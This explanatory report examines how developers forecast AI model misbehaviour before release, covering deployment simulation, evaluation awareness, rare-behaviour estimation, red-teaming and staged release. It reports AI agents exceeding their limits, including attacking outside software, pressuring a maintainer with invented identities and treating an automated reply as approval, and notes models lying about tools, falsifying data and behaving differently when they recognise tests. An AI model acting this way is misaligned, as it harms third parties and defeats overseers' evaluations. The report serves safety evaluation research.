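A developer with many users has such questions in its records. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove details that identify users, and cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
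2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast. Fix the grading instructions at this point.
5. After release, apply the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

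The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour it covered, eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, help with violent crime and encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The study's rates of misbehaviour describe only part of ChatGPT's use, because the conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study also excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files.

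Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation, filed a new set on 20 April, and did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts, but a developer deciding whether to launch would need forecasts before release. The studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

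Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways to forecast. One was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, a collection of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

### How good were the forecasts?

The result most favourable to the simulation concerns large changes. The simulation could be compared with challenging prompts on nine categories of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose by at least half or fell by at least a third. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, and challenging prompts did so in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were on extremist content, where the prompts produced no violations from any model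 and so gave no direction.

In the other 14 cases, where the changes were smaller, the simulation had no advantage. It was right in 8, and challenging prompts were right in 9. Small changes matter less, but nobody can tell which changes are large until after a release. A developer who sees a predicted rise therefore still has to judge whether it is one of the large changes, for which the simulation is more reliable.

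The simulation gives a rate directly, unlike challenging prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely by category, as this selection shows.

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
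|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. That is a strong result, because a forecast based on the previous model's rate would have missed the rise completely. But the simulation missed other rises of a similar size. Encouragement of emotional reliance became two and a half times as common, when the simulation had predicted a slight fall.

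The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess.

Over all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues found no support for their main hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates. The simulation did better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of cases, so large errors on common faults counted most. Without the invented facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation, but without its success in forecasting lies about tools, the average would have been much worse.

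The evidence that the simulation predicts rates better than challenging prompts do is also weak. The final analysis favoured the simulation in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, and they caution against treating the result as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release gave a p-value of 0.13. The team published every version, including a correction that made their method look worse.

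The team then looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A realistic replay should have produced the same rates as real use, but for the worst categories it did not. The errors therefore came mainly from an unrealistic simulation, and less from changes in what users asked. The team suspects it ran the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

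Even a test that replicated real use more closely would have to predict fault rates that change after release. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions after release, which may explain part of the weekly variation.

The audit for unknown faults has little evidence behind it so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have exposed it before release. They ran that check only after release, on one fairly common fault. With GPT-5.4 they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. Assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, they conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. Nobody has tested that assumption on a range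 of unfamiliar faults.

### Does the model know it is a test?

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which researchers study as evaluation awareness. A model may hide bad behaviour from its testers, or it may behave badly because it recognises that the situation is fictional and nobody will suffer. In both cases, the test result is a poor guide to how the model will behave in real use.

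Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a separate copy of the model complete conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment. They also searched for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
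|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The model recognised 99 to 100% of conversations from every group of traditional tests as tests. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The 26.8% rate of voiced suspicion in scheming tests comes largely from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the sample. In most of the other scheming tests, the rate was below 5%.

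Replayed conversations clearly look more natural than these tests. The model may still have been able to tell real use from simulated use, despite the similar rates for the two, because nobody showed it one of each and asked it to choose. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas before a real launch the new model would have to continue conversations that an older model had begun.

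That difference may matter. In *EvalDetectBench*, a study by LASR Labs and the UK's AISI, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge conversations that each of the six had written. All the judges found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use, so the verdict depended partly on which model had written the conversation. Replacing up to nine of the final messages with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend comparing a model with real conversations from its own model family, as OpenAI did.

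Their wider measurements also suggest that models recognize tests less reliably than OpenAI's figures imply. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The real conversations included many coding sessions, which probably look more like tests than ordinary ChatGPT use does. Scores also depended on how the question was worded, and a wording that worked well for one model could do hardly better than chance for another.

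Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated suspicion of a test had limited effect on its behaviour. Li and colleagues, however, point to experiments in which a model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness. Stated suspicion is also an incomplete measure of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

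*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Agents and outside auditors

A chatbot's reply is only text, so replaying a conversation harms nobody. An agent edits files, sends requests over a network and depends on systems that may have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

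Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulating model received the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra material and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model had it.

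When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The team also used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, and predicted that it would show more misalignment than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The paper does not compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The original session also helps the simulator less when a new model takes a very different path, which more capable agents are more likely to do.

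Williams and colleagues all work for OpenAI, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Outsiders could not fully repeat the work because the conversations are private. As a partial substitute, the team ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that researchers gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The simulation on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

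An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. When the reasoning was left out, the average error for misaligned behaviour on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor can therefore use a public collection of conversations to roughly check a developer's claims. WildChat may work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, since its conversations were all originally with ChatGPT.

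OpenAI's own graders do see the reasoning, and several categories depend on it. For example, the grader looks for signs in the reasoning that the model knew a statement was false before counting it as an invented fact. If future models' reasoning is harder to read, or if they learn to hide their intentions, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour stays the same.

### Rare behaviours

OpenAI does not expect deployment simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Replaying more conversations would lower that limit, but a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million would still probably not appear in a million replays.

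Statisticians have a method for such cases, called importance sampling. A researcher alters the model so that it misbehaves more often, then corrects for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one-thousandth of a case. In symbols, with N answers from the altered model:

P(harm) ≈ (1/N) × Σ p(y)/q(y)

The sum runs over the harmful answers y, where p is the original model's probability of giving each answer and q is the altered model's. With this method, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers to a given question. An ordinary sample of that size would most likely contain no harmful answers.

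*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare responses in stages. For example, the researchers find the prompts that produce the most extreme tenth of responses, then search similar prompts for the most extreme tenth again. Four such stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 responses and no access to the model's internals. The researchers used it to study excessively long and repetitive output in 12 models. But an algorithm assembled the prompts from fragments of words, and the researchers warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the fault occurs in real use.

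Importance sampling goes wrong if the altered model misbehaves in a different way from the original. In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues tested how serious this problem is. They asked a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, each of 20 questions 50 million times, then searched the one billion short responses for simple behaviours such as swearing, switching to Chinese or mentioning goblins. This gave them genuine examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000 to compare with the output of about a dozen methods on 21 tasks.

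No method produced realistic examples with little compute. Telling the model to misbehave or altering its internal signals took little compute but produced unrealistic examples, and using more than about 100,000 model runs barely helped. For instance, when asked what "get sandbagged" meant, the unaltered model on rare occasions gave an explanation that happened to contain a swear word, while the model with altered signals produced gibberish containing one. Training the model on genuine examples gave much more realistic results, but it needed about a million runs to catch up with the other methods because the genuine examples had to be found first. The less realistic methods also gave worse estimates of how often the behaviour occurred.

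The task was deliberately easy, with short answers, fixed questions and behaviours that a text search could detect. Every method did worse on two harder behaviours, encouraging suicide and falsely claiming to have a body, which another model had to judge. The methods that need little compute also did badly on two models with about 30 billion parameters. Xun and colleagues note that a method may still work well for a particular behaviour, but their benchmark shows that a developer should check an estimate made by importance sampling against genuine examples before relying on it. For a catastrophic failure, there may be no genuine examples to check against.

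### Which failures can developers forecast?

The evidence is strongest for faults that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies, in a chatbot whose users and tools stay much the same. Replaying conversations can reveal a large rise in these faults before release, although the previous model's rate is hard to improve on as a prediction when little has changed. The method would probably have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, which was common and already familiar to OpenAI's staff. The missed rise in emotional reliance, a similar fault, is a reason for caution. Emotional reliance may also develop over a long exchange, while the simulation replaces only one reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

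For rarer failures, a developer can sometimes estimate the order of magnitude of their frequency, but only if someone has already identified the behaviour and can produce realistic queries for it. This works better for known forms of misuse, such as requests for weapons instructions, than for unexpected failures. OpenAI has shown that it can convincingly imitate past agent sessions, but this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast of what a new agent will do.

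Past conversations contain little about tools that nobody has used yet, or about attackers who have only just learned what a new model can do. A larger sample or a better statistical correction can't add these situations, so testers have to invent them.

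## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers or difficult users to search for a system's failures. Testers invent the situations, so they can try tools and tactics that don't appear in records of past conversations. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible and often gives the developer something to fix. It doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use, and if testers find no failures, they may only have tried the wrong things.

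### How an exercise runs

The developer or an outside body first chooses which harms to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document issued with the new model on 3 September, describes three worst cases for cyberattacks: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, one that disrupts critical infrastructure, and a major break-in to the international financial system.

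The organiser then recruits testers who know the subject, such as virologists or hackers, and decides how much time and access they get. Some test the product as customers will see it and try to get past the filters that block dangerous requests. Others test a version without filters to learn what the model could do for an attacker who had got past them, or what it does when nothing stops it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested versions of Astra with and without safeguards. Some testers can also read the model's reasoning, which helps them tell a mistake from a deliberate act.

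People or other models grade the results against written criteria. Whether testers find a weakness also depends on how many times they try, as it does with rare failures in conversation. An attack that works once in 100 tries has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15. In one of OpenAI's stricter tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

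Finally, the developer fixes what the testers found, by retraining the model, adding a filter or limiting access, and then tests again. Repeating the old attacks shows whether the fix stops them, but a model can learn to refuse familiar attacks and still fail against new ones. OpenAI has a test of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI took half of the prompts for Astra's test from an attacking model not used in Astra's training, to check whether Astra could resist unfamiliar jailbreaks.

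### Who does the testing

Early red-teaming relied mostly on people writing prompts by hand. In 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by hired workers to get harmful answers from its models. The same year, researchers at DeepMind showed that one language model could write test questions for another. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August over 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention attacked chatbots from eight companies. By February 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release. That May it tested five models and found all of them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

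Experts are most useful for failures that take several kinds of knowledge to find. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two security flaws but at first thought that the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. A search for ordinary software flaws would have stopped there, but the team combined the two with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

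Public competitions bring in many more people. Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which participants attack AI models, and it uses selected attacks to test later models. Contestants have ideas that a small team would miss, but they focus on whatever the organisers reward.

In automated red-teaming, one model attacks another. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, can produce far more attacks than people can, and OpenAI also trains its models to resist those attacks. Its tests may therefore end up measuring resistance to its own attacker. The results for Astra suggest that this happens to some extent, because Astra improved much more against GPT-Red than against attacks collected by Gray Swan. Both OpenAI and Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page, could redirect an agent. In OpenAI's test with GPT-Red, the share of attacks that succeeded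 fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold drop. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contests and measured the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which fell from 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 8.5% for Astra. If each attempt is independent, the success rate for a single attempt fell only about 3.5-fold.

Government institutes can get developers to switch off safeguards for a test, consult national security agencies, and compare companies over time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* covers AISI's review of two years of testing, in which testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive models. Measuring this time is more informative than a pass or fail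 grade, because every system would have failed.

### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had disabled the developers' filters and allowed internet access, so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

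AISI found no evidence of real harm, so this was a near miss, though in several cases only an alert person prevented harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

Some of AISI's own choices contributed. Errors in the instructions led agents in some runs to conclude that they could not solve the task within its limits, although agents with correct instructions sometimes behaved the same way. As OpenAI points out in its account of the test, the instructions did say which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. They did not specifically tell the agents to leave people on the open internet alone, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models trained to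 behave well. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Evaluators, like lawmakers, can fall behind the technology. Anthropic traced four incidents of its own to tests that were supposed to be offline.

AISI now requires its staff to justify any internet access, and it is adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. These precautions make tests less realistic and may lead them to underestimate the danger, because an agent without internet access can't do everything that an attacker's agent could. Testing can also produce dangerous knowledge. OpenAI and Irregular, a private AI security company, ended up with working attacks on previously unknown flaws in widely used software while testing Astra, and they then had to report the flaws so that the software's makers could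 repair them.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

AISI's next major test of this behaviour used a pre-release version of Astra without its cyber filters. The test was entirely simulated, with other language models producing the responses of every tool and website, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether the model would mount a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on, even though nobody had asked it to and the software was outside the task.

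According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. OpenAI's system card reports that attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs (12%) to 2 of 500 after AISI ruled out use of the internet more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% may come from different versions of the test, so they may not be directly comparable.

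A similar test by OpenAI gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI gave agents some of the hardest problems from a collection of hacking exercises and planted an easier target nearby, which a well-behaved agent should have left alone. GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the planted target, and Astra never did. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also found a large improvement on a task where the model could falsify research data.

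| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target during a hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% of runs | 0% |
| Falsifying data in simulated research | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Attacking outside software during a hacking task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The results from OpenAI and Apollo Research alone would have suggested that Astra was much better at staying within its limits. OpenAI penalised unauthorised actions in training, though it says it did not build training tasks to match its planted-target test. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning the wider rule. It may also have recognised one or more of the tests as artificial, which AISI considers the main limitation of its own result. AISI based its test on attacks that models had recently attempted on real software projects. Detecting failures that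 no earlier model has shown is, according to AISI, an "urgent and open technical question".

OpenAI knew of AISI's finding before it released Astra, because the system card describes it. But in the seven-point safety overview that opens the card, OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and doesn't mention the attacks. The passage on AISI's test gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers learned that Astra had done worse than its predecessor only when AISI published the comparison on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

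OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, which drew on an internal report. The company has published only a summary of that report, so outsiders cannot tell how much AISI's finding influenced the decision. OpenAI argued, in part, that customers would get Astra with a monitoring system that can pause an agent and with the filters on, whereas AISI had switched them off.

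### Counting failures

Neither of AISI's tests measures how often agents attack outsiders in ordinary use. Most of the 19 actions in July came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had chosen a hard task, removed the filters and, by mistake, made the task look impossible in some runs.

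In the September test, a change in the instructions made attacks about 30 times rarer, which shows how much the result depends on such details. To forecast from either figure, a developer would need to know how often customers put agents in similar situations and how clearly they state the limits, and a red team does not collect that information. OpenAI's deployment simulation replayed 54,218 ordinary coding tasks from inside the company, and Astra's actions were flagged for serious misbehaviour in only 0.06% of them.

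### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from several months to days, according to people familiar with the work. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

Evaluators continue to report short periods of access. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. In 41% of samples at one setting, that reasoning mentioned that the model was being tested. Apollo Research concluded that, with so little time and so much evaluation awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way. AISI also had limited time and did not finish testing whether overseers could detect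 misbehaviour by Astra when it worked as an agent.

A few days is especially short for a model that can work on one problem for a day or more. OpenAI's experts had Astra try to break into a widely used web browser, without giving it any ideas. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, so a one-day test would have found nothing. It needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Irregular ran separate tests, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and methods differed, but Irregular's result alone would have made Astra look less dangerous than OpenAI's experts found it to be.

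Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later use. Anthropic also acknowledged that a short review could not properly test what worried it most, which was long tasks on a network.

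Evaluators also need time to build the tests. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

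Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to the result. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, nobody was defending the network, and the models' safeguards were off. Even allowing for the error, AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten for much longer. AISI published the results on 1 December, two weeks after customers received GPT-6.2 Astra, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards.

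### Is red-teaming for show?

Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University warned in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre. They found that exercises varied widely in purpose, participants and what the organisers disclosed. A developer usually decides what outsiders may test before a release, how long they have and which results go into the launch announcement, so it can advertise a test without acting on the results.

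Two cases from 2026 support the criticism. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings that undercut its claims about Astra's behaviour. Socket sells security software and has an interest in alarming readers, but the system card's overview has the same omission. Anthropic also made too broad a claim in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. Three days later it amended the document to make clear that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

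Defenders of red-teaming can point to changes it led to. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's expert tests of Astra led it to place the model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, and reaching it required the company to strengthen its safeguards and restrict access to the model's full abilities. Later in September, OpenAI halted the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes that decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had described.

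So the criticism is too sweeping, but these cases don't show that outside testers can stop a release the developer wants. News reports credited OpenAI's internal tests with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite AISI's finding. It is also hard to say how typical the successes are, because companies have more reason to publicise a test that led to a fix than one that changed nothing. The criticism would be much weaker if developers stated before testing which results would delay a release, and let outside testers publish when they choose. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level partly meets the first condition, but when Astra reached that level, OpenAI added safeguards and went ahead with the release.

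## What can be learned from releasing a model in stages?

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to more people or turns on more of its functions one step at a time, checking the results between steps. Early users bring their own purposes and habits, so they can show how often a failure happens in real work, which a red team cannot. A failure also reaches fewer people, and the developer can still stop the release. Of the methods in use, staged release comes closest to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. But the restricted releases of 2026 served mainly to give defenders a head start and to prepare safeguards, and most were too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

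A complete sequence has five stages:

1. Internal use, in which the developer's own staff work with the model.
2. Selected testers, whom the developer chooses and often binds by contract.
3. Limited customers, such as vetted companies or a small share of subscribers.
4. General access, in which anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, free or for a fee.
5. Open weights, in which anyone can download the model and run it.

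Few models go through all five. Most frontier models never reach the last stage, and some developers publish the weights at once.

### What the developer must decide beforehand

Developers learn little from a stage of a release unless they have decided what to watch for. OpenAI's trial of a GPT-4o update did not reveal that the model was sycophantic because the company measured only whether people liked it.

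The developer must also decide how long to observe the model at each stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard timetable, although substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A stage can reveal a harm only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear.

Finally, the developer needs a stopping rule that specifies in advance which results will prevent the next stage. It might decide to halt the release if there are ten confirmed cases of an agent deleting files without permission among 50,000 users. If it waits for the results before choosing a number, staff who have spent months preparing the launch will be tempted to explain away bad results. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders check whether the developer followed it.

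### How many users, and for how long?

A hypothetical example shows how sample size and latency interact. Suppose a model harms one user in 20,000, and the harm becomes visible only after 60 days of use. Suppose also that everyone in the trial starts on the first day and the developer recognises every case.

| Trial | Visible cases to expect | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 users for 30 days | 0 | 0% |
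| 5,000 users for 90 days | 0.25 | about 22% |
| 100,000 users for 90 days | 5 | over 99% |

The percentages are calculated the same way as those for rare failures in conversations. Adding users to the 30-day trial would not reveal the harm, because nobody in it reaches day 60. If the developer then released the model to 1.2 billion people, the harm would affect 60,000 of them.

Even five cases may not be enough if the harm also happens to people who don't use the model. Suppose one person in 1,000 would suffer the same harm during the trial period without using the model. Among 100,000 users, the developer would expect about 100 such cases, give or take 10 by chance, so five extra cases would not stand out. The trial would need about 1.6 million users for the extra cases to reach twice the chance variation, and the developer would have to know the usual rate exactly.

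Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep stages short. A typical model leads Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, which is less than the 60 days in the example. A developer that waited 90 days before general access would usually release a model that a rival had already overtaken.

The developer can partly avoid this problem by opening the model to everyone after 30 days while continuing to follow the original 100,000 users. The first cases of harm among these users will appear when most other users have had the model for only 30 days, which leaves about a month to change or withdraw it before the same harm becomes visible in the general public. This helps only if stopping use at that point prevents the harm and the developer runs the model on its own servers.

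### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The audience was the same at each stage. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from smaller versions to decide about larger ones.

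The nine-month staged release produced useful research on how readers respond to machine-written text. Partners at Cornell University showed people hand-picked fake news stories generated by the model. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two largest versions was about 75%, close to that for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. A staged release should produce findings like this one, which suggested that the last step would add less risk than the one before it.

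Other results from small models applied less well to large ones. A simple detector recognised text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy, but text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest version. However, detectors that OpenAI trained on the output of small versions did worse on the output of large ones, so a defence that works at one stage can fail at the next.

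The evidence on misuse was reassuring but limited. OpenAI monitored public forums and found no direct misuse, only some discussion of it and a small number of explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical skill, and OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had attracted them. It acknowledged that it could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals by watching forums. Even though OpenAI had seen no direct misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute, another partner, found that GPT-2 could produce ideologically consistent text after they retrained it on four collections of extremist writing.

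Researchers disagreed about the release. Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, argued that publishing large models helps people defend against them, because GROVER was 92% accurate at recognising the kind of fake news it generated. Solaiman and colleagues replied that publication also makes misuse possible and that no detector is perfect. Students at Brown University reproduced the model and published their version, partly to show that it could be done. A student in Munich also reproduced it but, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish. OpenAI conceded that withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 would not stop a determined group from copying them, since it had already described the model and published a small version.

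OpenAI said that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its next steps. It was watching for the right thing, but it did not specify in that statement how much misuse would have stopped a release. This made it easy to treat the quiet forums as permission to continue.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, describes the aim as giving the software industry time to prepare. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that about 50 partners had access at first and that Anthropic added more in June. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic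 published a 244-page account of the model without announcing any plan to sell it. A stopping rule could not have applied, because no next step was planned.

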